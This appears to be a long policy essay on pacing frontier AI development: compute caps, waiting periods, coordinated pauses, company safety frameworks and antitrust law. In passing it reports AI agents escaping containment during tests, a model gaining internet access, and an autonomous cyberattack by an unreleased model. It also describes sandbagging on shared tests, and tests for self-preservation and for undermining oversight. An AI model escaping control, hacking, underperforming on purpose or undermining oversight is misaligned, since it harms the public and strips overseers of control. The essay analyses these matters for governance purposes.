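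The most obvious way for a company to cheat is to mislabel its work. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* suggests minimum shares of perhaps 70% for customers and 25% for safety research. The group worries that an outside firm could pose as a customer, use the model to generate training data and sell the data back to the developer. It would therefore ban developers from buying AI-generated data or training on customers' data. It would also make them publish their safety research, including code, with few exceptions. A company that did capability research under the safety label would then pay the whole cost and share the results with its rivals. Chips that auditors don't know about are a more general problem. Lifland (2026) points out in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* that they offer a way around essentially any limit on research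 inputs.

Some rules about compute do not slow AI development. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) models a developer that can take extra compute for safety research from either its customers or its capability research. Taking it from customers delays no capability, yet in the baseline it cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 51%, which is within one percentage point of the result under the best rule Gan tested that also cuts capability research. However, the model limits how long the regulator can delay each capability, which restricts what slowing development can achieve.

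Banning a model's release reduces both misuse and revenue, but the developer can still use the model to build the next one. The ban may even speed up that work, because chips that would have served customers can be used for research. Most of the Hugging Face attack came from an unreleased model. IFP, an American innovation policy think tank, adds that a growing gap between the models inside a company and those outside could give the company a dangerous amount of power.

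A limit on internal use would bar a company from using a new model in its own operations until the model had passed certain checks. Until then, staff couldn't use it to help with code and experiments, though they could still train a more capable model with older tools. The rule would have to exempt testing, or nobody could check the model. It therefore wouldn't have stopped OpenAI's agents, which broke out during a test.

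The narrowest of these limits covers only the use of AI for AI research. *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags* (elifland and romeo, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, distinguishes a lag, under which researchers may use only models that are at least a certain number of months old, from a freeze, under which they may never use models above a set capability. The AI Futures Project suggested a lag of about nine months. Human research, sales and large training runs could all continue. AI research is hard to tell from ordinary work, since a model that tidies up a company's code may also be speeding up its experiments. Auditors would have to look at what the model was doing to decide whether it counted as AI research.

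One political advantage of a lag is that developers who think recursive self-improvement is hype have less reason to refuse it. The lag slows developers a lot if AI is about to accelerate its own development, but otherwise has little effect on them. Getting the skeptics to agree matters when one unworried company can keep all the others racing.

Whether to limit compute or AI researchers depends on which of them is holding progress back. In *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, Tadepalli (2026) models the speed of software progress as proportional to L^0.55 × C^0.45, where L is research labor (human or AI) and C is research compute. Under this formula, halving compute alone slows progress by 27% and halving labor alone slows it by 32%, though these figures are only illustrative because the exponents are assumptions. In practice a compute cap slows progress more than this,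 because AI researchers also run on compute. METR attributed 80% of the past year's acceleration in Anthropic's research to AI. Tadepalli puts AI's share below half, after allowing for the extra chips a company would buy to keep faster researchers busy, and takes this as a reason to restrict compute. elifland and romeo think compute caps are about as good as lags or slightly better, and would ideally use both, the cap for its immediate effect and the lag for later.

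An agreement could also limit the danger directly. The AI Futures Project gives the example of a rule that no company may run more than a 1% risk of existential catastrophe per month, as judged by outside assessors. This would reward a company for using safer methods as well as for slowing down. But three companies each running a 1% monthly risk would reach a combined risk of 40% in about 17 months. The estimates would also depend on judgment, and companies would press the assessors to lower them.

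### When a model fails a test

In *Coordinated Pausing* (2023), Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett proposed letting a test result start the pause. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, describes how their scheme would work:

1. Assessors test frontier models for dangerous capabilities.
2. When a model fails, its developer pauses further work on it.
3. The other developers receive notice and pause work on similar models.
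4. Researchers investigate the capability and look for ways to make it safe.
5. Work resumes once the models meet safety thresholds that the parties defined beforehand.

Suppose five developers agree that a model fails if, without human help, it takes over more than two of ten simulated company networks. Developer A's new model, still in post-training, takes over six. A stops training it and lets only the investigating team run it. A tells the others that a model of this size has failed the hacking test, but doesn't tell them how it was trained. B is training a model of about the same size and pauses too, while C, whose model is a tenth as large, carries on. A's investigators trace the ability to training on security exercises. They retrain the model without those exercises, and it still takes over four networks. They then add a monitor that cuts the model off when it begins an attack. With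 the monitor, the model takes over one network, and A resumes training ten weeks after the failure.

It isn't clear that A should have resumed, because the model can still hack and a monitor is what stops it. If the agreement applies the threshold to the model without its safeguards, A may have to stay paused for a long time. If it applies the threshold to the model with its safeguards, the model is safe only as long as the monitor works. B has lost ten weeks over a model it never saw, and the parties must decide whether B can restart when A does or must pass its own test. They also have to define "similar." C's model is small, but if C used the same security exercises, perhaps it should have paused too.

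The scheme also discourages developers from looking hard for dangerous capabilities, because the one who looks hardest is likely to find them first and be the first to stop. One of IFP's criteria for good policy is that it shouldn't systematically disadvantage cautious developers, and this scheme would disadvantage them if each company wrote its own tests. A common test helps, although a company might train its model to do badly on it. The AI Futures Project expects auditors to be able to catch this, for example by giving the model extra training on the tested skill and seeing whether its score jumps.

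Alaga and Schuett describe four versions of the scheme, with increasing commitment:

- Each developer decides for itself whether to pause, under public pressure.
- Developers sign an agreement to pause under set conditions.
- Developers each contract with the same auditor, who runs the tests and triggers the pauses.
- The law requires developers to test their models and to pause when one fails.

Voluntary pausing could work in a stag hunt if companies sent notices quickly and believed each other's, but in a prisoner's dilemma company B would use company A's ten-week pause to get ahead. A signed agreement at least makes a breach unmistakable. A shared auditor removes the temptation to write easy tests and can tell B to stop without revealing much about A. A legal duty is the most reliable version within one country, but it binds nobody outside it. A direct agreement between competitors carries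 the most antitrust risk.

### Starting, stopping and deciding

A trigger can be a test result, a date, an accident or a milestone in AI progress. A date is unambiguous, but one chosen in advance may come too early or too late. The AI Futures Project is confident that aggressive pacing should begin by the time AI has fully automated software engineering, which its members' median forecasts put between 2027 and 2030. Some members would begin now. Waiting for the milestone is risky because the government might change its mind, or might recognize the milestone only after developers had passed it.

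IFP proposes an "if-then" rule. Policymakers would first set thresholds by specifying which kinds of automated AI research are likely to pose severe risks. If developers crossed one, the government would encourage them to move compute and staff to serving customers, building new applications or working on safety. People who disagree about how AI will develop could accept the same rule, because anyone who expects AI never to reach a threshold expects to lose nothing. Progress under the rule could still be much faster than it is today, depending on where the thresholds are set.

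Ending a pause may be harder than starting one. A pause of fixed length is predictable, but it can run out before anyone has made the models safe. Making the end depend on a safety condition avoids that problem, but developers may never meet the condition, or whoever judges it may weaken it. Developers could also quickly make up the lost progress after a pause. AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* argues that a limit on training compute leads to rapid progress later only if it ends suddenly (or somebody evades it) and progress can largely return to where it would have been. A temporary agreement should therefore raise its limits in stages, especially if chips have accumulated during the pause.

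The type of limit affects how much power goes to whoever applies it. Compute shares leave relatively little to argue about, and a cap applies to every company equally. Deciding whether a model's safeguards are good enough takes judgment, which a government could use to punish a company it disliked. Limits that track the actual danger more closely require the parties to place more trust in whoever applies them.

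### The waiting period

A waiting period avoids some of these disputes. For a fixed time after training, a developer may not use a model to help build more capable ones. The period starts when training ends, so nobody has to show that the model is dangerous. In his November 2026 essay, Amodei proposes a legal waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days for models with significantly greater capabilities. A qualified agency could lengthen the period substantially. He wants a workable line between mundane uses, such as writing code to filter training data, and an AI that builds its successor without human understanding.

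He also announced that Anthropic would adopt a 14-day wait as an experiment and delay its next training run. The wait applies to each model that advances the frontier and restricts only research aimed at making future models more capable.

The Swedish mathematician Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers a 14-day wait hopelessly inadequate. He supposes that there will be six more generations of Claude between the start of full recursive self-improvement and the point when nobody can stop it. Six waits would add up to 84 days. He calls his assumptions optimistic, because there may be far fewer than six generations and because he assumes that all progress stops during each wait.

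Progress wouldn't stop, because researchers would carry on with the previous model. Let w be the wait in days, and let s be how many times faster research goes with the new model than with the old one. During the wait, the old model does work that the new one would have done in w/s days. Each generation therefore costs w − w/s days, or w(1 − 1/s), provided that it takes longer to build than the wait lasts. Over six generations, the total delay in days is:

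| Research speed with each new model | 14-day wait | 60-day wait | 90-day wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| All research stops during the wait | 84 | 360 | 540 |
| 2 times the old speed | 42 | 180 | 270 |
| 1.5 times | 28 | 120 | 180 |
| 1.25 times | 17 | 72 | 108 |

Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, uses a much more detailed model and gets results close to the table's row for 1.5 times the old speed. A 14-day wait throughout the period of rapid progress delays AI that can do nearly all white-collar work by a median of about four weeks, and a wait of 60 to 90 days delays it by about three and a half to five months. Lifland stresses that these figures are highly uncertain. The figure for the longer wait is based on the rule starting in January 2027 and covering every incremental improvement to a model.

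That last assumption is generous. Developers update models continually, and the parties would have to decide whether each update restarts the waiting period. If it does, a company that updates its best model every month may never get to use it for research. If it doesn't, a company can turn an old model into a much better one without waiting. Sales are another gap, because if Anthropic sold a new model on the day it finished training, a rival could use the model for research while Anthropic's own staff waited.

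Amodei defends starting small by arguing that even a short wait keeps a new model from being used immediately to develop its successor, and he says Anthropic may lengthen the wait over time (The Straits Times, *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI*, 2026). Häggström replies that someone on course to destroy the world should take any chance to delay it, whatever rivals do, and that Anthropic should stop altogether.

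Häggström is right that the delay is tiny relative to the danger he has in mind, and Amodei recommends a wait at least four times as long. But whether Anthropic should wait longer on its own depends on what its rivals would do. If they kept going, a longer wait might change which company reached the dangerous point first but barely change when that happened. For the same reason, a 14-day wait that only Anthropic observes delays AI development worldwide by less than the table suggests. The experiment is more useful as practice, because it can show whether a company can keep a model out of its own research, and where the rule has gaps, before a law or an agreement depends on the rule.

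### Terms between countries

Limits on quantities are the easiest to carry over from an agreement between companies to one between the United States and China. Either government could accept a date, a maximum size for training runs or a number of chips to switch off without agreeing on what a computation was for. Limits that depend on what the computation is for are much harder to carry over. Enforcing a cap on capability research means going through a company's records and sorting its work into categories, and enforcing a waiting period means seeing what a model is doing inside the company.

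American developers could give each other that kind of access. The AI Futures Project lists representatives of other companies among the possible auditors, along with independent assessors and government agencies. A contract or a court can protect the trade secrets that companies would worry about revealing. Neither government could count on such protection after a military rival's inspectors had seen how its best models worked.

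The notice in Alaga and Schuett's scheme would be especially awkward between governments. When company A tells company B that its model has taken over six of ten networks, B learns that it should check its own model. If the US government tells the Chinese government the same thing, it reveals that an American company has a new cyberweapon, which gives Chinese intelligence a reason to steal it. The governments could agree to share only that a pause had occurred and the broad type of danger, but then the other side would have to stop work on "similar" models without knowing what they had to be similar to.

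An international pause arranged with no time to prepare might need cruder terms than a domestic one. The AI Futures Project suggests that each country might have to shut down most of its AI chips for a time, because subtler limits would take too long to set up. It also thinks an international agreement could last for years or even decades, while the United States could slow down alone for only about a year before China caught up. The two governments could therefore start with crude limits and refine them later. But the longer the agreement lasted, the more idle chips both sides would have if it collapsed.

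## What the companies have promised and done on their own

A developer can slow down without an agreement, because nobody can force it to train its next model on schedule. If developers reliably slowed down when the danger rose, coordination would be a much smaller problem. By late 2026, they had been making written promises for three years and had slowed down three times, twice at OpenAI and once at Anthropic.

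### Promises and their exits

In July 2023 Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for safety research and sharing good practices. Amazon and Meta joined in 2024. Members have since agreed to tell one another about vulnerabilities and threats, but membership does not limit how fast they develop AI.

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, the closest the companies have come to a joint promise to stop. The signatories included OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and one Chinese developer, Zhipu. Each promised to set thresholds at which a model's risks would become intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if it couldn't keep the risks below them. Read literally, this is a pause agreement that includes a Chinese company, but each company chose its own thresholds, ran its own tests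 and judged its own results, and nobody could penalize a company that broke its promise.

The companies wrote their thresholds into documents called safety frameworks. Anthropic published the first, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023, and OpenAI followed in December. The 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has two levels. OpenAI may not release a model that reaches "High" until it has sufficiently reduced the risks. If a model reaches "Critical", OpenAI needs safeguards even while developing it. A group of OpenAI's leaders recommends which safeguards are enough, top management can reject the recommendation, and a committee of the board oversees the decision. OpenAI's *Paris summit update on voluntary commitments* (2025), which reports on its earlier promises, calls the framework "a living document", and OpenAI can rewrite it at any time.

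The leading frameworks also allowed companies to relax their commitments depending on what their rivals did. In 2024 Anthropic added that it might lower its required safeguards if a rival was about to pass a dangerous threshold without equivalent safeguards, reasoning that its own contribution to the risk would then be small. Google DeepMind wrote in February 2025 that its adoption of its protocols might depend on whether others adopted similar ones. In April 2025 OpenAI said it might adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It said it would first confirm that the risk had changed, announce the adjustment, and stay more protective than the rival.

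These clauses are candid about the companies' incentives. They also let the least careful developer release the others from their promises.

Anthropic had gone further than the others by committing to pause training if its models' capabilities exceeded its ability to control them. It dropped that commitment in February 2026 (Axios, *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*, 2026). Anthropic argued that the world could end up less safe if one developer paused to implement safety measures while others continued without them, because the least careful companies would set the pace and the careful one would lose the position from which it does safety research. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told TIME that unilateral commitments made little sense while competitors raced ahead. Under the new policy, Anthropic promises regular public risk reports and safety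 efforts at least equal to its rivals'. It would still delay development if it believed both that it was leading the race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant.

Chris Painter of METR, which evaluates frontier models, told TIME that the change suggested Anthropic was moving into triage because methods for assessing risk weren't keeping up. He also worried that without fixed thresholds the danger could rise gradually, with no single moment that set off an alarm.

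Anthropic's reasoning is sound if rivals would ignore its pause, but it leaves out the trust that an unconditional promise builds. Restraint in a stag hunt depends on that trust. Anthropic's old policy gave its rivals one competitor they could count on to stop at a known point. Its new promise to delay only when in the lead gives them much less assurance, particularly when the companies can't agree on who is leading.

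### The 2025 joint evaluation

In the summer of 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models, and they published the results in August. Anthropic tested four OpenAI models for flattery, willingness to help with misuse, self-preservation and attempts to undermine oversight. It found that o3, one of OpenAI's reasoning models, behaved about as well as Anthropic's own models or better. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were much more willing to help simulated users with tasks such as synthesizing drugs and planning attacks.

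OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 on following the right instructions when instructions conflict, resisting jailbreaks (prompts meant to get around a model's safeguards), factual accuracy and scheming. The Claude models handled conflicting instructions well but resisted jailbreaks less well than OpenAI's reasoning models. On the accuracy tests, the Claude models declined to answer up to 70% of the questions, while OpenAI's reasoning models answered more and got more wrong.

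Each company accessed the other's models through the developer API, with some safeguards switched off. The API offers only released models. Sharing an unreleased model would have shown a direct competitor how far the company's research had progressed. Even this limited access was sensitive. Around the same time, Anthropic cut off a different OpenAI team's access, accusing the team of breaking its terms of service, though an OpenAI co-founder said the two matters were unrelated.

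So two rivals can examine each other without government involvement and publish results that embarrass them both. But a company can't learn whether its rival has slowed down by testing a released model, because that depends on the models the rival hasn't released. An exercise like this one could not have covered the model responsible for most of the Hugging Face attack.

### The endorsements of September 12

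The four biggest laboratories endorsed a slower pace within nine hours of Amodei publishing his first essay on pacing, according to *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026).

Sam Altman had already written in August that the whole field would have to coordinate on shared safety standards, and that OpenAI would "act unilaterally in the meantime" (ABC News, *OpenAI pauses some AI training after autonomous cyberattack*, 2026). In the days before the essay, he told his staff that OpenAI might coordinate a voluntary pause with rival laboratories (Siddiqui, *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*, 2026). On the Saturday, he backed Amodei's call for pacing.

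Elon Musk backed it too. He had also signed the 2023 pause letter but announced xAI four months later, so his signature has been a poor guide to what his companies do. Demis Hassabis added his support that evening, consistent with his answer in January when asked whether he would pause if everyone did. *'All Together Now' in AI* (Parekh, 2026) also counts Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, among the supporters, and notes that the US and Chinese governments both left it to the companies.

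Altman, Musk and Hassabis endorsed slower AI development in general terms, but none of them committed his company to a date, a limit on compute or a test result that would make it stop. The Business Times' *Anthropic CEO urges slower AI development as Altman, Musk rally behind call* (2026) noted at the time that it was unclear how far the companies would go in imposing limits on themselves. The endorsements still have some value, because a company that has publicly supported pacing will find it more awkward to oppose a law that requires it. They also led to a lawsuit.

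### What OpenAI stopped, and for how long

OpenAI had slowed down before any of this. According to *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), immediately after the Hugging Face attack the company stopped running frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet. It soon restored a restricted way of running code, then cleared other work case by case. On August 7 it concluded that Astra, an unreleased model that had no part in the attack, might have reached the Critical threshold for hacking ability.

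On August 18 OpenAI announced that it had paused reinforcement learning, the reward-based part of post-training, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run stayed on hold, along with many projects that used Astra. Smaller training runs, other research and product work continued. OpenAI reported "great cost and delays to frontier research," and estimated that its new monitoring would add about 20% to the computing cost of whatever it monitored. *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (Forlini, 2026) describes this as the first time OpenAI had paused any development over safety concerns.

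OpenAI's slowdown is the best evidence that a voluntary framework can restrain a company. OpenAI had already committed in writing to safeguards during the development of any Critical model. When its tests suggested that it had such a model, it slowed down without waiting for anyone else. Four days earlier, Anthropic had said that its most capable models wouldn't need a pause if it followed the safeguards in a 186-page report, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026).

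Several things weaken the evidence. OpenAI had just discovered that its research systems couldn't contain its own agents, a problem that a company has selfish reasons to fix before going on. It was already rewriting the framework, because its models were reaching thresholds that dated mostly from 2023 (Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026)). The delay was also short, since Astra was on the market by September 11, five weeks after OpenAI decided that it might be Critical. By then Astra was using so much computing power that OpenAI had stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 plan, as Siddiqui reports.

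The second pause was broader. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from September 20 to October 1, after a research model gained limited access to the internet, according to the company's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026). The August measures were supposed to prevent this kind of escape, so two weeks had apparently not been enough.

During that pause, OpenAI published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*. A safety case is a structured, evidence-based argument that a system is safe enough to operate, and the aviation and nuclear industries already use them. OpenAI now thinks developers should have to produce safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement-learning run, though it treats full safety cases as an aspiration. In November it added that frontier training would run without an internet connection, and that it could halt a research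 job's output within 35 seconds of an order to stop (日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026)). The halting system would be useful under any future agreement, since a company needs the ability to stop before it can promise to do so.

Westover (2026), in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, argues that nobody yet knows how to make a compelling case that a model capable enough to be dangerous is safe. The people who judge safety cases will therefore have little basis for their decisions, and they will be under great pressure to let work continue. He expects companies to carry on much as before "with a stamp of approval." Westover is writing about a system with outside auditors, and a company that judges its own safety case has even less to stop it.

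Both of OpenAI's pauses began after something went wrong, or nearly did, inside the company. They are evidence that a frightened company will stop to repair its own systems. An agreement on pacing would be harder to follow, because it would require a company to slow down in response to the state of the whole field even when its own systems seem to be working.

### Anthropic's six weeks

On November 30 Amodei announced that Anthropic had put off the initial training, or pretraining, of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. He wrote that no incident had prompted the delay and that the company wanted time to improve the security of its models' trained parameters and the quality of its alignment work. According to *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas 2026), the company moved more than 100 technical employees from frontier development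 to safety projects. Anthropic has also paused general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve.

Amodei called a six-week delay substantial, saying American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. He also promised to extend the delay if Anthropic isn't satisfied with its progress by January (ABC News, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, 2026).

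The AI Futures Project modeled the six-week delay and found that it would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days, about 5 to 7% of its length, although Lifland thinks the true figure is slightly higher. The effect is small because the project assumed that research and development would continue while the training run was delayed. Researchers can still use the existing Claude models and run experiments, and a run that starts in January can use whatever they learned in November and December. The project thinks Anthropic's 14-day waiting period would have more effect if the company kept it up throughout the period of rapid progress. Even a much longer wait would fall short of the extra year or two Amodei hopes for. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) used the same project's model and concluded that his proposals in their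 present form wouldn't achieve that goal.

The estimate measures only one kind of benefit. A hundred people working on safety for six weeks do about eleven and a half person-years of work, and security would improve before there was a more capable model to steal. Whether these benefits justify the delay depends on what those people get done, which nobody outside Anthropic can yet judge. But the delay does almost nothing to slow AI down, and a pacing agreement that limited only the start dates of training runs would have the same defect.

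### Money, staff and disagreement about the danger

Anthropic announced its delay eleven days after going public in a share offering that raised $81 billion, the largest ever. Dave Karpf, a critic of technology executives' manifestos, pointed out in September that the company was telling investors about a $30 trillion market while its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a slowdown. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) accepts that Amodei's concern is probably genuine but observes that he was "not worried enough to delay going public." Managers of a listed company have to explain a late product to shareholders who bought in expecting growth.

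Anthropic's stock surprisingly rose on the day of the announcement, closing up 15.9% at $106.45. The week before, it had fallen below its $83 offering price, as Parekh notes, citing Reuters. Perhaps investors concluded that the delay would cost little, liked the idea of legislation that would bind competitors, or were responding to other news. One day of trading isn't enough to tell which. It does show that a listed company can announce a modest delay without its share price falling. Losing a whole product generation to a rival would test shareholders' support much more severely.

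Staff mostly push their companies to slow down. Altman's talk of a voluntary pause followed resignations and public warnings from former researchers. The July employee letter, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), now has 1,386 signatures. One signer at OpenAI, Leo Gao, wrote, "To survive, we must coordinate to slow down the race" (Axios). But the letter describes intense competitive pressure on each company not to slow down alone. A company that slowed down alone for long might also lose people who want to work on the best models. Karpf mentions rivals offering top engineers eight- or nine-figure pay.

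Reports differ on whether AI is speeding up AI development. METR estimated in November that Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, largely because of help from AI. A month before, Google DeepMind had reported no significant speed-up in its own work, even though AI wrote most of its production code, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). Its internal index of capabilities had risen at a steady rate, and a human still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. Its latest model scored above the trend, which the company attributed to more compute and investment.

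The two companies could both be right about themselves, since they may use AI differently and they measured different things. Google DeepMind's position may also be shifting. In late November one of its leaders, Koray Kavukcuoglu, said that AI's help in building its successors was a major factor in the company's recent gains (The News International, *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*, 2026). But in October a Google executive who supported pacing in principle had an honest reason to think it was too early. One company that isn't worried can keep the others racing, so this disagreement may be a bigger obstacle to pacing than greed.

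### The race to the top

Amodei argues that voluntary action works despite all this, through what he calls a "race to the top." A company that adopts a responsible practice attracts better staff and customers, so its rivals copy the practice to compete. For example, he asks new recruits who chose Anthropic because of a particular practice to tell the companies they turned down, and he writes that after a few such conversations those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. Published safety methods spread in a similar way. He denies that this means rushing to build safe AI before someone else builds unsafe AI, but he concedes that the strategy works best for the leading company and that leading also speeds up the whole field.

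The safety frameworks partly support him. OpenAI published its framework three months after Anthropic did, and Google DeepMind followed five months later. But companies can copy weaker promises as readily as stronger ones. Anthropic added its exit clause in 2024, and the other two added theirs the next year.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Anthropic is racing to build superintelligence so that it can also lead a race to set an example, and that this draws other companies into both races. He considers even Anthropic's safety standard badly inadequate. Amodei admits that a company could also set an example from second place. OpenAI arguably did so in August, when it slowed down first.

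On November 18, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit research group, published a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company" on the grounds that it warns against self-improving AI while racing to build it first. The organizers also cited Anthropic's February decision to drop its pledge to pause. The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026) lists the computer scientist Judea Pearl and the psychologist Steven Pinker among the signers, who ranged from safety researchers to people who want AI development to go faster. Amodei would answer that without Anthropic, the race would be left to less careful companies. That may be true, but every company in the race can say the same about its rivals, so the argument doesn't distinguish a safe company from an unsafe one.

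Karpf thinks Amodei means well, but objects that his proposals all happen to benefit Anthropic and will change if they get in its way. This objection applies whether or not Anthropic is better than its rivals. Amodei compares embedded evaluators, for example, to the supervisors who work inside banks, and Karpf replies that those supervisors are there because the government requires it and can impose enormous fines. He argues that an evaluator whom Anthropic pays well depends on Anthropic, while one who earns a fifth of what the engineers at the next desk earn will eventually apply for a job there. He expects the evaluators to be more like Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that approved Enron's books.

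Part of this is out of date. Karpf accused Amodei in September of wanting the industry to regulate itself, but in November Amodei asked for mandatory testing by government agencies or licensed outsiders, and for government power to block the training of dangerous models. Such a law could be good even if it suited Anthropic. But Karpf's description of the voluntary measures fits what has happened so far. OpenAI chose when to end each of its pauses, Anthropic will decide in January whether six weeks was enough, and the company that made the firmest promise to stop withdrew it before having to keep it.

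## Antitrust law and agreements to slow down

OpenAI and Anthropic each slowed down on their own, which American companies are free to do. But an agreement between competitors to slow down is highly suspect under antitrust law, which protects competition between businesses. A court could hold such an agreement illegal without considering whether it made anyone safer.

### What the Sherman Act prohibits

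Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890, the main American antitrust statute, outlaws every "contract, combination ... or conspiracy" in restraint of trade. Read literally, that would cover most business contracts, because a company that promises its goods to one buyer can't sell them to another. So since 1911 the Supreme Court has read it to prohibit only unreasonable restraints. A plaintiff has to prove that separate companies made an agreement and that it restrained trade unreasonably.

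An agreement between companies can violate antitrust law even if it isn't written down. Courts look for a common understanding, which they can infer from meetings, messages, or conduct that would make no sense for a company acting alone. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, notes that in a criminal case the agreement is itself the offense, so prosecutors don't have to prove that anyone carried it out. Customers who sue for damages do have to show that the agreement harmed them.

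Courts judge most agreements by the rule of reason, under which they study the market and weigh an agreement's harm to competition against any competitive benefits. Defendants win most of these cases. But agreements between competitors to fix prices, divide up customers or restrict output are illegal per se. Once a plaintiff proves such an agreement exists, the defendants may not argue that it was reasonable or that they meant well.

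A coordinated pause looks a lot like a restriction of output, such as an agreement among oil companies to pump less so that customers pay more for less oil. If five AI developers agree not to train or release better models for six months, their customers wait longer for a better product, and no developer loses business to a faster rival. In *NCAA v. Board of Regents* (1984), a college football case, the Supreme Court wrote that limits on output are ordinarily illegal per se because they are so likely to harm competition. It made an exception where a product couldn't exist unless competitors agreed on something, as football teams must agree on the rules of the game. AI developers could try to argue that nobody can sell very advanced AI safely without a common pace. Even if they got the exception, they could still lose. The Court applied the rule of reason to the NCAA's limits on televised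 games and struck them down.

A joint delay in releasing models restricts output most clearly. A joint cap on the share of compute used for capability research does so less clearly, since customers would get more service now and less capable models later. A joint waiting period before developers use new models internally wouldn't directly restrict any sales. Companies could argue that courts should judge these milder limits under the rule of reason. But a plaintiff would point out that each is meant to make better products arrive later than they would under competition.

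A sympathetic US administration can't make an agreement to pause AI development legally safe just by declining to enforce antitrust law, because state attorneys general and private plaintiffs can also sue. Private plaintiffs bring most antitrust suits, and those who win collect three times their losses. At the federal level, the Justice Department can bring civil or criminal cases, and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can bring civil ones. An individual convicted of a criminal violation can get up to ten years in prison.

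### Four versions of a coordinated pause

Alaga and Schuett proposed that when one developer's model fails a safety test, the other developers should pause similar work. Felstead rates the legal risk of each of the four versions of their proposal.

A developer that decides on its own to pause faces little antitrust risk, because a case under Section 1 of the Sherman Act requires an agreement. Its chief executive can still create legal risk by talking about a pause too specifically. The FTC enforces a separate statute against unfair competition, and it treats an invitation to collude as a violation even if nobody accepts. In 2010 the truck-rental company U-Haul settled FTC charges that it had invited a competitor to raise prices, partly through its chairman's remarks on a call with investors. An AI executive who says "We will stop for 60 days if our rivals do" is making an offer of much the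 same form.

A signed agreement to pause carries the highest antitrust risk. The developers would be committing to limit research and supply, so a court might well treat the agreement as a restriction of output and hold it illegal per se.

Using a common auditor is somewhat safer, because each developer makes its promise to the auditor rather than to its rivals. But each has promised to stop when a competitor's model fails, so the contracts together work like one agreement. Felstead thinks an independent auditor using objective tests, with no discretion over the result, would help the developers argue for the rule of reason.

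A legal duty to pause carries no antitrust risk, because a company that obeys a statute isn't conspiring with the others who obey it.

OpenAI's charter shows how easily a unilateral promise can turn into an agreement. The company promises to "stop competing with and start assisting" a careful rival that comes close to building human-level AI first. OpenAI could stop competing on its own, but it would need the rival's consent to assist it. Felstead (2026), in *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations*, argues that carrying out the clause might then amount to an illegal agreement to restrict output. The charter doesn't define which rivals would qualify or how close they would have to be, so the clause may never take effect.

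These grades create a dilemma for anyone designing a pause, because the version with the least legal risk, in which nobody promises anything, also gives rivals the least reason to stop. As Felstead points out, the commitments, notices, inspections and penalties that make a pause credible are also evidence that an agreement exists and of what its terms are. Price-fixing cartels face the same temptation to cheat and use the same measures against it, so courts have learned to look for those measures. An outside evaluator who reported each developer's internal progress to its rivals would help them trust one another, but would badly weaken their defense before a jury.

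### Is danger a defense?

AI developers could defend an agreement to slow down by arguing that its purpose is to protect the public. The Supreme Court considered a similar argument in *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978). The society's code of ethics prohibited engineers from bidding against each other on price. The society argued that without the ban, clients would choose the cheapest engineer, who would cut corners and endanger the public.

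The Court rejected the engineers' safety argument without examining whether competition would really have made bridges less safe. It called the argument "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act," because Congress had already decided that competition produces better results. Under the rule of reason, a defendant may argue that a restraint helps competition, but not that competition itself is harmful. The Court added that making exceptions for potentially dangerous goods and services would amount to repealing the statute. AI companies would be making nearly the same argument as the engineers if they defended an agreement to slow down by saying that AI is too dangerous for them to compete on speed.

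Felstead sees some merit in treating AI differently, because the possible harm is catastrophic and would fall mostly on people who never bought the product. A court might therefore view pauses more favorably if they are triggered by a test result and monitored by an outside body. But the harm to outsiders distinguishes AI less than it seems to, because a collapsing bridge also kills people who never hired the engineer, and the Court still ruled against the engineers. The difference in scale is real, but the Court's reasoning makes no exception for very large dangers.

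Developers would do better to argue that their agreement makes the market work better. Buyers can't easily judge how safe a model is, so a common testing standard might let developers compete on safety and might persuade cautious customers to buy. This is a respectable defense of shared tests, but it is much less convincing for an agreement to stop training, which gives buyers no new information and leaves them with fewer models to choose from.

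Even a company with a good defense might spend years in court before a final ruling, while facing claims for triple damages and suits by several states at the same time. The time and expense could deter a developer from cooperation that a court would eventually have approved.

### The carmakers and smog

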